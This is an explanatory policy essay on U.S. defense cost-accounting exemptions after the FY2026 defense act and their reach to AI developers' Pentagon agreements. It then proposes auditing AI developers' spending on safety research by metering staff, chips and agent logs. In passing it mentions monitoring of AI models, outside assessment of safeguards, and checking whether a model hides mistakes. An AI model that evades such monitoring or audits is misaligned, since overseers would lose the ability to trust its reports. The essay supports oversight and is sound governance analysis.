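An auditor can ask for a chief executive's determination only if the company charges research to the government under the cost principles. Most companies that sell to the Pentagon can now avoid those principles, and the leading AI developers appear to be among them.

### Ways around the rules

The Cost Accounting Standards Board's *Increase of Monetary Thresholds and Other Matters Related to Cost Accounting Standards* (2026), a final rule of September 1, lists the exemptions from CAS, which include three of the main ways a company can fall outside the standards. Two other ways, other transaction agreements and nontraditional status, come from separate laws.

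- A company can sell a commercial product or service. If airlines already buy a weather radar, the Air Force can compare its price with theirs and has no need of the maker's research accounts.
- It can win a firm-fixed-price contract in a competition, as long as it did not have to certify its cost data. Rival offers are supposed to keep the price down.
- It can be a small business, which is exempt from every standard whatever type of contract it holds.
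- It can sign an other transaction agreement, a form that Congress created mainly for research and prototypes. These agreements fall outside both CAS and the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so the two sides negotiate any accounting terms themselves.
- It can qualify as a nontraditional defense contractor, which means that it has not performed a Pentagon contract or subcontract under full CAS coverage for at least a year before the government asks for offers.

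Until December 2025, a company not subject to the Cost Accounting Standards (CAS) still had to follow most of CAS 420 if the government paid its actual costs, because the cost principle for independent research and development required it. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 removed this requirement for nontraditional contractors, which include all small businesses.

### The fiscal 2026 act

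President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 on December 18, 2025. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) and Inside Government Contracts describe its cost provisions, which are in three sections.

| Requirement | Before the act | Under the act |
|---|---|---|
| CAS can apply to a contract (section 1806) | Above $2.5 million, once the company had won a covered contract of at least $7.5 million | Above $35 million |
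| Full CAS coverage (section 1806) | From $50 million of covered awards | From $100 million |
| Certified cost or pricing data (section 1804) | Above $2.5 million | Above $10 million, for contracts made after June 30, 2026 |
| Cost principles for nontraditional contractors (section 1826) | Applied when the government paid or analyzed costs | Do not apply, whatever the contract's value |

A covered contract at a business unit below the $100 million threshold gets modified coverage, which consists of four standards and does not include CAS 420.

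A company must provide certified cost or pricing data when competition is too weak to show that its price is fair. It certifies that the data are accurate, current and complete, and may have to repay money if they were not. Section 1826 also exempts nontraditional contractors from this requirement and from the Pentagon's rules on accounting, estimating, purchasing and other business systems. The Pentagon could already grant such exemptions at its discretion, according to Redstone GCI's *2026 NDAA Expands the Benefits of Being a Non-Traditional Defense Contractor*, but the act made them mandatory.

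Suppose the sonar company spends $4 million on research, and its Navy contract accounts for half of its costs but 70 percent of its staff. Under the old rules, it charged the Navy $2 million. Now the company and the Navy have to agree in the contract on how much of the research the Navy pays for. If the company negotiates an allocation by headcount, it would collect $2.8 million. The Navy can refuse this method, but only if its negotiator notices the difference.

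Some limits on costs still apply because they are in statutes rather than in the cost principles. Dan Ramish, a lawyer interviewed in Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules*, gave the limit on alcohol as an example. He expected the Pentagon to replace about 75 pages of rules with a much shorter set. He also said that the exemption covers only defense contracts. If the sonar company has a cost-reimbursement contract with NASA, it must still account for that work under the old principles.

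The list of exempted rules includes Part 31 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation but not the Pentagon's supplement to it, which contains the requirement to describe research projects in DTIC's database. A nontraditional company large enough to meet the reporting threshold might therefore still have to describe its projects, even though the Part 31 principle that this requirement supplements would no longer apply to it.

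The Pentagon can set the exemption aside for a particular purchase. The head of the contracting activity must justify the decision in writing, and Congress must receive notice within 60 days. The notice must explain how officials first tried to adapt the purchase. Ramish and Crowell & Moring expect this to be rare.

### Who counts as nontraditional

The legal definition of a nontraditional defense contractor excludes only 7.5 percent of the firms in the defense market, according to George Mason University's *Baroni Center Releases Inaugural Government Contracting Trends and Performance Index* (2025). The estimate dates from July 2025, before Congress raised the thresholds for the cost accounting standards, so the share is probably lower now.

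The 92.5 percent is a share of firms, not of money. Few companies are under full coverage, but they are very large. The Cost Accounting Standards Board counted 773 of them across the government from fiscal 2020 to 2024, with contracts worth $1.22 trillion. The name "nontraditional" is also misleading, since many of the firms outside full coverage do ordinary work. The George Mason researchers found that small businesses mostly do work such as civil engineering, building maintenance and administrative services.

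Some of the firms that qualify as nontraditional defense contractors are old and very large. The Government Contractor's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026), by two lawyers who advise contractors, argues that any foreign arms maker will always qualify, because the regulations subject foreign companies to only two of the standards and so never to full coverage. The lawyers concede that Congress probably did not have such companies in mind. An American company with hundreds of millions of dollars in defense sales can also qualify if all those sales came from contracts it won in fixed-price competitions.

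The test applies to each legal entity separately, at least until the Pentagon writes regulations that treat a corporate family as one. Suppose the radar company's signal-processor subsidiary has never held a fully covered contract. It sells $20 million of processors to the radar unit for the Navy's cost-reimbursement contract, and the Navy pays for them as a direct cost. The Government Contractor contends that the subsidiary's exemption still covers its products as they move through the supply chain, so auditors lose their basis for asking how much of the price was research or profit. That argument is untested, and the Pentagon could reply that the cost principles still bind the radar unit and normally let it charge a transfer from an affiliate only at cost.

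A company can also regain its status as a nontraditional defense contractor. If its last contract subject to full Cost Accounting Standards coverage ends in March 2027, it can qualify again for purchases that begin a year later. The lawyers advise companies to put the date in their calendars.

The Senate's version of the 2026 act would have gone further and tied nontraditional status to IR&D itself. Washington Technology's *NDAA would let large contractors keep ‘non-traditional’ status indefinitely* (2025) reported that a company would have qualified if it allocated less than $1.1 million a year of research and bid costs to cost-reimbursement contracts. A company with billions of dollars in fixed-price defense work could have kept the status permanently. House and Senate negotiators removed the provision, according to Washington Technology's *Expanded ‘non-traditional’ contractor definition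 dropped from final NDAA* (2025).

The George Mason researchers would prefer a narrower definition and suggested looking for companies with venture capital, fast-growing commercial sales and meaningful spending on research that the government does not reimburse. This is closer to what people usually mean by an innovative supplier. But the Pentagon does not audit unreimbursed research, so it would need another way to check the spending that companies report.

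### From statute to regulation

Congress gave the government 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to put the new CAS thresholds into regulations. The Pentagon acted first, issuing a deviation on July 30 that raised the threshold for full coverage to $100 million on its own contracts. On August 19, DCAA told its auditors to confirm that a business unit meets the new threshold before auditing its disclosure statement, according to Redstone GCI's *DoD Class Deviation Raises Full CAS and Disclosure Thresholds to $100 Million*. The CAS Board's September 1 rule added the $35 million and $100 million thresholds to the regulations, effective 30 days later.

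The Board expects the $35 million threshold to remove about 60 percent of the business segments now under CAS but less than 10 percent of the dollars. Full coverage would fall from 773 entities to 564, and those 564 would still hold $1.21 trillion of the $1.22 trillion in contracts. The 209 that would drop out averaged at most about $58 million in contracts over five years.

What happens next to those 209 may matter more for research accounting. A business unit that no longer meets the test for full coverage can move its existing contracts to modified coverage at the start of its next accounting year, if it has no unresolved violations of the standards. A unit that does so on January 1, 2027, could be nontraditional by January 2028. Its new Pentagon contracts would then be exempt from the cost principles as well, so neither version of the CAS 420 rules would apply to its research.

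Section 1826 needed no regulation to take effect, but in June 2026 The Government Contractor found that the Pentagon's purchasing rules did not yet reflect it and that most contracting officers did not know about it. A company can also lose the benefit by certifying its cost data out of habit, because it is still liable if the data are wrong.

The Cost Accounting Standards Board has also been cutting the standards. In July 2026 it removed 68 of the 72 requirements in four of them, which covered the recording of buildings and equipment as assets (CAS 404), paid leave (CAS 408), depreciation (CAS 409) and the cost of materials (CAS 411), because it judged that GAAP now had comparable rules. Smith reported that the Board kept a few protections that GAAP lacks, including one that stops the government from paying for the same depreciation twice when contractors merge. In September the Board also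 rescinded CAS 407.

These repeals should have little effect on the research costs companies claim. A laboratory's depreciation still counts toward a research project's overhead, and the Board did not expect companies to change how they calculate it.

The Pentagon has meanwhile asked companies what else to cut, in a letter dated July 31 and released in August. Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Seeks Industry Feedback on Contract Accounting Reforms* that the letter's signers, Michael Duffey and Michael Powers, who run the department's purchasing and finances, wanted accounting changes that would lower costs for commercial suppliers.

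### The fiscal 2027 bills

Congress had not yet finished the next defense act in early November 2026, when an industry representative told Federal News Network that work on it would start almost immediately (*The terms that govern how companies bring innovation to government*, 2026). *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate versions as of July. Neither version's reforms were as sweeping as the previous year's, and the comparison includes nothing that would reverse section 1806 or section 1826.

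Several proposals would still affect what information the government can get. One would require public reporting of other transaction agreements on the same terms as ordinary contracts. Others call for risk-based checks of contractors' business systems and a report on streamlining the defense audit agencies.

Both chambers also want companies to report large price increases. Obis's *Senate lawmakers bring back acquisition reforms dropped from final 2026 NDAA* says the Senate version would require a contractor to tell the Pentagon when a product costs over 25 percent more than the contractor bid or the government paid the year before. A contractor would have to report a sonar whose price rose from $10 million to $13 million, for example. The report would not show whether research, materials or profit had caused the increase, which is the kind of information the cost rules were written to provide.

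### Whether the exemptions are worth it

The argument for exempting companies from the cost rules begins with the large fixed cost of compliance. If an accounting system that satisfies the government costs $2 million a year to run, that is 10 percent of revenue for a newcomer with $20 million of defense sales, but 0.04 percent for a contractor with $5 billion. The newcomer may reasonably decide to sell to other customers, leaving the incumbent with one fewer rival. The Senate Armed Services Committee has complained that the standards favor incumbents in this way, and Inside Government Contracts observes that many companies limit their government business specifically to avoid the standards.

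It is harder to say how many suppliers the rules keep out. The Board received nine sets of comments on its new thresholds, eight of them from industry associations, contractors and a consulting firm. All supported the change, but none included figures on its effect. The George Mason survey is slightly better evidence. Contractors said that ease of doing business, profit and steady partnership would encourage them to innovate. But the survey covered existing contractors, so it left out the companies that stayed away.

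Officials still have to decide whether a price is fair, and for nontraditional companies they now have to do it without cost data. They can judge the price of a weather radar by what airlines pay for it, but a new torpedo sensor with one maker and one customer has no other sales to compare.

The Board drew this distinction when it decided how CAS applies to contracts under which the government places orders over several years. If one company holds such a contract alone, it faces no competition for later orders. The Board kept CAS in place on these contracts because the government could become locked in. They accounted for $262 billion of orders in fiscal 2024, more than a third of all federal contract spending. Section 1826 makes no such distinction and exempts a nontraditional company's products whether or not there was competition for the order.

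Congress would have done better to base the exemption on how the price is set. When a company sells a commercial product or wins a real competition, the government has other evidence of value, and the company's research accounts add little. When a company wants the Navy to reimburse its costs without competition, the government lacks that evidence, and the costs are no easier to judge because the company is new to defense work. The Pentagon already seems to miss the cost data, since its August memo asked suppliers for actual costs.

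The government has so far lost little information about research, because large contractors file nearly all the entries in the project database, and most companies of that size will remain under full coverage. But it gives up the chance to get information about companies that later become large suppliers.

### AI developers' agreements

AI developers fit several of the exemptions. The Government Contractor lists AI firms among the typical nontraditional companies, and in *New Year, New Rules for Department of War Contractors*, BRG expects section 1826 to help them in particular. A developer that sells the Pentagon the same model it sells to businesses can also claim to be selling a commercial service.

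The best-known agreements date from the summer of 2025. On June 16 the Pentagon announced a "fixed amount" prototype other transaction agreement, worth up to $200 million, with OpenAI Public Sector LLC, the arm of OpenAI that sells to governments. The Pentagon committed about $2 million at the start and expected the work to end in July 2026. On July 14 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement.

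It is unclear from these announcements which agreements are still in force. The expected end date for OpenAI's work has passed, and the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out publicly in early 2026 over the company's limits on military uses of its models. The ceilings are also a poor guide to what the government has paid, as the first $2 million for OpenAI suggests.

Nontraditional firms can pursue other transaction agreements directly, while traditional contractors usually have to team up with a nontraditional firm or share the cost. Because these agreements are outside CAS, even a very large one is not a fully CAS-covered contract. An AI developer can therefore do a great deal of business this way without losing its nontraditional status.

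DCAA probably has no research costs to audit under the OpenAI agreement, because the government pays a fixed amount. The two sides could have included an audit clause anyway, but there is no mention of one in the announcement. The public description of the other three awards does not show how the government calculates payments. If any of them depend on recorded costs, officials would want a way to check those costs, though not necessarily through DCAA or the Part 31 rules.

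A large cost-reimbursement contract would change this. Suppose a developer that has never had a fully CAS-covered contract receives a cost-reimbursement contract for $150 million without competition. Because the developer was nontraditional when the government asked for its offer, a literal reading of section 1826 would exempt it from the cost principles. But that section does not exempt anyone from CAS, and a single award of that size brings full coverage. The developer would have to follow CAS 420, but no general rule would determine which of its research costs the government would pay.

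Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government would see accounts for far more of an AI developer's research than the share it pays for. Suppose the developer spends $5 billion a year on research, and the Pentagon contract makes up 0.5 percent of the cost base over which it spreads that sum, so $25 million is charged to the contract. To check that charge, auditors would need to examine the $5 billion pool, or at least a sample of the projects in it. A developer that prefers to keep its research accounts private therefore has a strong reason to insist on a fixed price, even if the government offers to pay for part of its research.

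## Applying the same accounting to AI safety spending

AI developers can sell to the Pentagon without disclosing their research accounts, so anyone who wants to know what a developer spends on safety has to rely mostly on what the company chooses to report. Companies and researchers have published several figures for what developers spend on safety or should spend, but these measure different things.

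### Pledges and reported figures

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The paper's list of relevant work includes interpretability (research into how a model arrives at its outputs), tests for dangerous capabilities, work on bias, and defenses against AI-enabled cyberattacks. A company that counted everything on the list would report a much higher share than one that counted only the first two.

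OpenAI had made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it set up a team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It promised that, over four years, the team would get 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by that point. Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialized chips. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited a half-dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got close to that amount. Managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 and did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

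One of Kahn's sources said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 percent. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured could do 100 units of work a year. OpenAI owed the team 80 units if it meant 20 percent a year for four years, and 20 units if it meant 5 percent a year. It might also have meant to give 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. An auditor with full access in early 2024 could have determined how much compute the team had received, but not whether OpenAI was behind schedule.

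More recent proposals do not share a unit either. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that developers commit a quarter of their compute, rather than their budget, once their models reach a set score on a capability index. The figure comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a measure of how the company divides its compute. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20 went to safety research, and the share was about 12 percent for AI-based R&D work alone.

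Anthropic called these figures conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers (models that screen for misuse). The company also noted that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so the share does not represent its overall effort. A single week is also a short sample, and a large training run that started on July 21 could have changed the result considerably.

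*OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports a figure OpenAI gave in August 2026 for its new monitoring. The 20% matches the company's 2023 pledge only by coincidence, because monitoring is part of the cost of operating AI systems safely and the pledge was for research.

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. According to the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' interests against "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) listed ten main takeaways from the filing, including roughly $800 billion of compute commitments and $131 billion on hand. None of the ten is a figure for safety spending. The filing may still contain one, but a prominent figure would probably have made the list. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness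 to bear real costs for safety.

Outsiders have tried to estimate the share that goes to safety from published research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* did this, and a commenter objected that none of the developers publish most of their work on making language models more capable. If a company publishes its safety research and keeps the rest secret, this method will make its safety share look high regardless of what it spends.

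SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, does not seem to require developers to publish compute figures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) recommended that developers add these figures to the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, which would hardly be necessary if the law already required it. They wanted the figures to move later into financial filings or a regulation with real penalties.

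### The nearest proposals

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that developers should regularly report how they use their compute and have outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland aims to slow AI development. An agreement to limit research does little if a company can continue the research on chips that nobody monitors.

Under Dean and Larsen's method, a company would log every computing job, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In their example, research that makes models more capable takes 64 percent of a company's compute and other research takes 4 percent. The rest serves customers, runs safeguards or sits idle, so other research is about 6 percent of all R&D compute, close to Anthropic's figure.

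Neither proposal appears to draw on government contract accounting, and nobody seems to have published a plan to apply the methods of CAS 420 to AI safety. The design below adapts the defense rules and borrows from the compute proposals where those rules depend on timesheets.

The accounting measures dollars rather than chip-hours because safety work and other research use people and chips in different proportions. Suppose a developer has two teams of 20 researchers, each of whom costs $1 million a year. One team studies interpretability and uses $5 million of compute. The other trains a new model and uses $400 million. Safety then accounts for half of the researchers, 1.2 percent of the compute and 5.6 percent of the total cost, which includes both.

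### What would count as a safety project

Before work starts, the company would label each project as safety-only, shared or other R&D. A safety-only project would be research whose main purpose is to find, measure or reduce harm that AI systems could cause, and whose results are not used to improve a product. A shared project would serve both safety and product quality.

Some costs should stay out of all three. Running classifiers on customers' requests is an operating cost, which the developer could report on a separate line, much as defense contractors account for manufacturing engineering separately from research. Testing a model for biological risks should be left out when a government pays the developer to do it, because the developer isn't funding the work. Advertising about safety should also be left out because it isn't research.

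People will still argue about where the boundary lies. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would settle doubtful cases against the company, because they would rather classify harmless work as capabilities research (research that makes AI more powerful) than miss real capabilities research. Dean and Larsen go further and count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety.

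This makes sense for a limit on capabilities research, but it is a poor measure of safety spending. For example, a better test of whether a model is lying will probably also help the company build a more reliable product. Under a strict enough reading of "any", very little safety research would qualify. The shared label avoids this problem by keeping mixed work visible without adding it to the safety-only total.

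An auditor needs something more concrete than the company's stated purpose. One possibility is for the company to relabel a safety-only project as shared from the date its data or code is used to train a product. This approach resembles Judge Bryson's test for contract research, which depends on a document's wording rather than an engineer's intent. The approach has a similar weakness, because a researcher can carry an idea between projects without moving a file.

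As under CAS 420, the company would collect costs by project. Each project would have a dated record of its purpose, leader, label and expected cost. An auditor could then compare the original purpose with what the team did.

### Metering people, chips and agents

The company could assign researchers' pay to projects as defense contractors do. Many researchers probably work on one team for months, so the company could charge their pay to that team's project by default and record only the exceptions. Auditors could check the assignments by interviewing people at work.

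However, pay is becoming a less useful guide to who does the research. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own, don't earn wages or fill in timesheets.

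A company can meter the chips its AI agents use. Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Dean and Larsen propose that the log for each research job include its owner, chip type, chip-hours, code and datasets, as well as the agent that started the job and any further jobs or agents that the job started.

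These links would let a company carry a project number from a researcher's first instruction to all the work that follows from it. If a researcher asked an agent to find out whether a model hides mistakes, and the agent launched 40 experiments, the company would charge all 40 to the same project. If the agent also sped up the company's training software, an auditor who read the code could move the cost of that work out of that project.

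Agent logs are better evidence than timesheets of what work was done. They are not much better evidence of its purpose, because the company still chooses the project number. The logs are also far too long for auditors to read in full. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 alone. Auditors would need AI to sort the records, but they should not rely on the developer's model to check the developer's claims. They could run a different model over the whole log and review a random sample themselves.

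The company also has to set a price for chip time. Suppose its research uses 100 million chip-hours at a cost of $2 each, and 5 million of those hours go to safety. Safety then accounts for $10 million of the $200 million total, or 5 percent. If the company charges only safety projects $4 an hour, on the grounds that a cloud customer would pay that much, safety appears to cost $20 million out of $210 million, or 9.5 percent.

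CAS 420 requires a contractor to account for the costs of a research project as it would for those of a contract. Under the same rule, an AI developer would use the same price for the same chip on every project and divide the cost of idle chips among projects in proportion to their chip use.

### A training run that serves both purposes

Training adjusts a model by running it on large amounts of data. A single run can teach a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to answer ordinary ones better, and much of its cost is therefore shared between safety and product quality.

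Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on R&D in a year. Of this, $500 million goes to safety-only projects and $1 billion to one training run that serves both purposes. If the company counts a fraction *a* of the run as safety, then:

safety share = ($500 million + *a* × $1 billion) ÷ $10 billion

| Part of the run counted as safety | Safety spending ($ million) | Share of R&D (percent) |
|---|---|---|
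| None | 500 | 5 |
| Half | 1,000 | 10 |
| All | 1,500 | 15 |

The company does the same work in every row. If it had pledged 10 percent, it would miss the target, just meet it or exceed it by half, depending on the row. If it had pledged a third, as Bengio and colleagues wanted, it would miss the target whatever the choice of *a*. The treatment of shared costs matters most when a company is near its target, which is also when it has the most reason to count them in its own favor.

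An economist might suggest counting only what safety added to the cost. Suppose the run would have cost $900 million without its safety goals, so safety added $100 million and the share is 6 percent. But a run for safety alone might have cost $300 million, so product quality would have added $700 million. The two additions come to $800 million, and the remaining $200 million would have been needed for either purpose. The estimates also depend on runs that never took place, so an auditor would have little to test them against.

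Defense contractors can divide the cost of shared research among contracts in proportion to each contract's cost. There is no comparable base for dividing AI research costs between safety and product quality, because both are properties of the same model and nobody can total the cost of each separately.

It would be better to report mixed work separately than to choose a fraction of it to count as safety. The developer would report 5 percent for safety-only work and, on a separate line, another 10 percent for a run that served safety among other purposes. A reader who thinks half of the run should count would get a total of 10 percent. Anthropic's figure and Dean and Larsen's method both leave mixed work out of the safety total, but a separate line would show how much was left out.

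Some costs inside a shared run have a clear purpose. If the developer spent $60 million on staff and data solely to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, it could move that sum to the safety-only line, and the share would rise to 5.6 percent. Almost any training run could include some safety training, so without itemized costs, a company could label $6 billion of ordinary training as shared and let readers overestimate its safety spending.

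Under separate reporting, a developer that builds safety into its main training would show a lower headline share than one that funds an isolated laboratory, even though it may do more good. Some managers would respond by moving researchers into a separate team whose work is easier to count. That risk is a good reason to publish both lines with equal prominence.

### Rules set before the year starts

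The developer would publish its practices before the year starts, like a contractor filing a disclosure statement. It would set out the labels, the price of compute, the treatment of idle chips and how it assigns staff who work on several projects. If it later changed a practice, it would publish the results under both methods. If it switched from counting half of every shared run to counting all of them, for instance, the share in the example would rise from 10 to 15 percent, and readers could see that the accounting change caused the increase.

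Total R&D should be checked as carefully as the safety figure. If the developer moved $2 billion of its other research to an affiliate and left it out of the total, total R&D would fall to $8 billion and the safety share would rise from 5 to 6.25 percent. To prevent this, the developer could reconcile its project accounts with the R&D expense in its audited financial statements, including subsidiaries. Financial auditors already examine that expense, but they have no reason to ask how much of it went to safety.

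A share can also change sharply because the total it is measured against changes. The blog version of Larsen and Dean's proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), gives a second example, in which a company shifts compute away from capabilities research. Research outside capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent of all compute, less than a threefold increase. Its share of research compute rises much more, from about 6 to 37 percent, because capabilities research has shrunk. Publishing dollar amounts alongside the shares would show how much of such a rise came from additional safety work.

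### The audit and the penalty

Like the Pentagon's reviews, an AI audit would need both accountants and technical specialists. An accounting firm could trace wages and chip costs, but it would probably struggle to tell an interpretability experiment from an attempt to make a model faster. AI safety researchers could tell the two apart, but few know how to audit accounts.

Some of the second group already have access to developers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will assess how well OpenAI's models behave and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. Anthropic plans to host outside evaluators from several organizations and let them monitor key metrics, including those it published in September. Anthropic's arrangement could grow into a cost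 audit, though neither is one now.

The auditors should test a random sample of projects in full. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects outside capabilities research, drawn in proportion to compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabeled project about 96 percent of the time. If only 2 percent were mislabeled, the chance would be about 45 percent. The auditors would still have to recognize the mistake, so they would need to look at code and talk to researchers as well as read the description.

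Dean and Larsen think stronger measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6 percent of total compute, that would be accurate enough to detect whether a company had cut capabilities research from 64 to 20 percent, but too imprecise to check a safety category of 4 percent. A cost audit would therefore have to examine safety projects more closely than a compute limit requires.

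The penalty is harder to adapt, because an AI developer has no reimbursement to lose. If a developer claimed $500 million of safety work and had to withdraw $100 million of it, its reported safety share would fall from 5 to 4 percent. If it only had to publish that correction, it would be no worse off than if it had told the truth, apart from the embarrassment.

One remedy would be to make the company pay the withdrawn amount to independent safety researchers. That would be too little if auditors missed most false labels. If they caught three in ten, the payment would have to be about three and a third times the overstatement to cancel the expected gain, which is close to the triple damages under the False Claims Act. As with contractors, a company with good controls that makes an honest mistake should only have to correct it.

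Each year the company would publish its safety-only, shared and total R&D spending, the cost of its safeguards, and a breakdown into staff and compute. The auditors would add the amount they had rejected, the error rate in their sample and a short description of the sampled projects. They would also have to sign off on the dollar figures, because otherwise the report could end up like the Pentagon's database, where many completed projects have an estimated cost of $1.

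### Why a developer would agree

Without reimbursement, an AI developer might reasonably refuse an expensive audit that could only embarrass it.

Some AI developers may want outside verification of their safety spending even if no one pays them to accept it. If several companies agree to move resources from capabilities to safety, each will want proof that its rivals have done so. Lifland similarly argues that compute reports would let a company credibly show how it uses its chips. The outside assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic also show that developers will sometimes allow outside review without being paid to.

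A company that volunteers for an audit can stop when the results become awkward, and rivals may never reach an agreement. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a promise to host evaluators but delay other measures until the whole industry adopts them. The companies most likely to volunteer already spend a lot on safety, and their figures would provide no information about those that refuse.

A government could recreate the defense bargain by paying for part of the work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) mentions a 2025 paper in which Jones asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. If the government used such a tax to reimburse developers for 20 percent of their audited safety costs, the company in the example would receive $100 million for its $500 million in safety costs and would have a reason to keep good records. It would also gain $20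 million for every $100 million of product research it passed off as safety research.

### Relabeling

AI developers would have reasons to stretch the definition of safety, as Newport News stretched the definition of independent research. If the company in the example relabeled $300 million of product testing as safety, its safety share would rise from 5 to 8 percent.

Dean and Larsen count misclassified research among their greatest concerns, and they note that it can happen without explicit deception. A team that makes a coding agent follow instructions more reliably can sincerely describe the work as safety, and its manager will have no reason to object if the company is short of its target that year.

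Labeling work in advance, recording where its results go and testing at random would make false labeling harder, as would protecting employees who report it. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require AI developers to protect whistleblowers in general.

The definition would remain imperfect, but how much this matters depends on how the number is used. A reader who wants to know whether a company spends roughly 5 percent or 30 percent on safety can tolerate a good deal of relabeling, but a regulator enforcing a limit cannot. Larsen and Dean consider a 15 percent cap on capabilities compute. Under such a cap, a company could continue research that its rivals had given up by labeling it falsely, and that incentive would probably be much stronger than the wish to report a better safety share.

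### Secrets

A complete log of research jobs would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service because it would show which methods a developer was testing and how much it had spent on each. Even the published totals could reveal something, since a sudden $1 billion on the shared line suggests a large new model.

Most of this information never has to leave the company. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and rules on publication. Auditors could examine project records under similar terms and take away only totals and approved descriptions. Rivals would learn less from annual figures than from the two-week reports that Dean and Larsen suggest, and much of the research would be old by the time the annual figures appeared.

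The sampled descriptions require a more difficult compromise, because AI developers would have even more reason to be vague in public than defense contractors have in the Pentagon's restricted database. The auditor could keep a detailed description and publish a shorter one, with a statement that the two agree. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor on this, but they could at least see that a named organization had checked.

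### What spending leaves out

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* treats safety knowledge as a stock that builds up and reduces the hazard from AI. An audit would measure what a developer spent to add to that stock but not how much it added, and a developer can spend a lot on safety without learning anything.

Spending can fall as safety work improves. If AI agents halved the cost of the developer's safety experiments while its other spending stayed the same, the safety-only share would drop from 5 to about 2.6 percent. A company worried about its published share might keep using the more expensive method.

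These are good reasons not to treat the share as a safety score. Bengio and colleagues propose something closer to one, the safety case, in which a developer must give a structured argument, with evidence, that its system will stay within acceptable limits of risk. If a government could require only the share or a safety case, it should choose the safety case.

Outsiders would still need audited accounts to find out whether a company kept a promise to spend a fifth of its compute or a third of its budget on safety, since safety cases don't show this. If a company's safety spending fell steadily while its models became more powerful, it should also explain why, even if the reason was that experiments had become cheaper.

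### Procurement, securities law and statute

A government could require audited safety figures from any developer that wants to sell to it, for example through an other transaction agreement. But the government is a small customer. The Pentagon's 2025 award to Anthropic was worth at most $200 million, while Mowshowitz puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. A developer that objected could give up the contract, and the requirement wouldn't reach companies that sell nothing to the government.

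Securities law has more force against a public company, because investors can sue over false statements that matter to them. Dean and Larsen favor financial filings partly because chief executives and boards would want to be sure of the numbers before signing them. But the liability helps only if the company publishes a figure, and the government doesn't check that figure beforehand. Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy or adequacy. Investors may also care less than the public does about a modest overstatement of safety spending, and companies that stay private don't file these documents.

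A statute could cover every large developer, set one definition, give auditors a right of access and impose the penalty that a voluntary scheme lacks. The main danger is that lawmakers would then set a minimum share. If they required a third, the developer in the example would need about $3.3 billion of safety spending but would have $500 million. It could fund $2.8 billion of new safety research, or it could count the shared run in full and look for another $1.8 billion of existing work to relabel. It would have much less to gain from inflating its figure in this way if the law required only disclosure and an audit.
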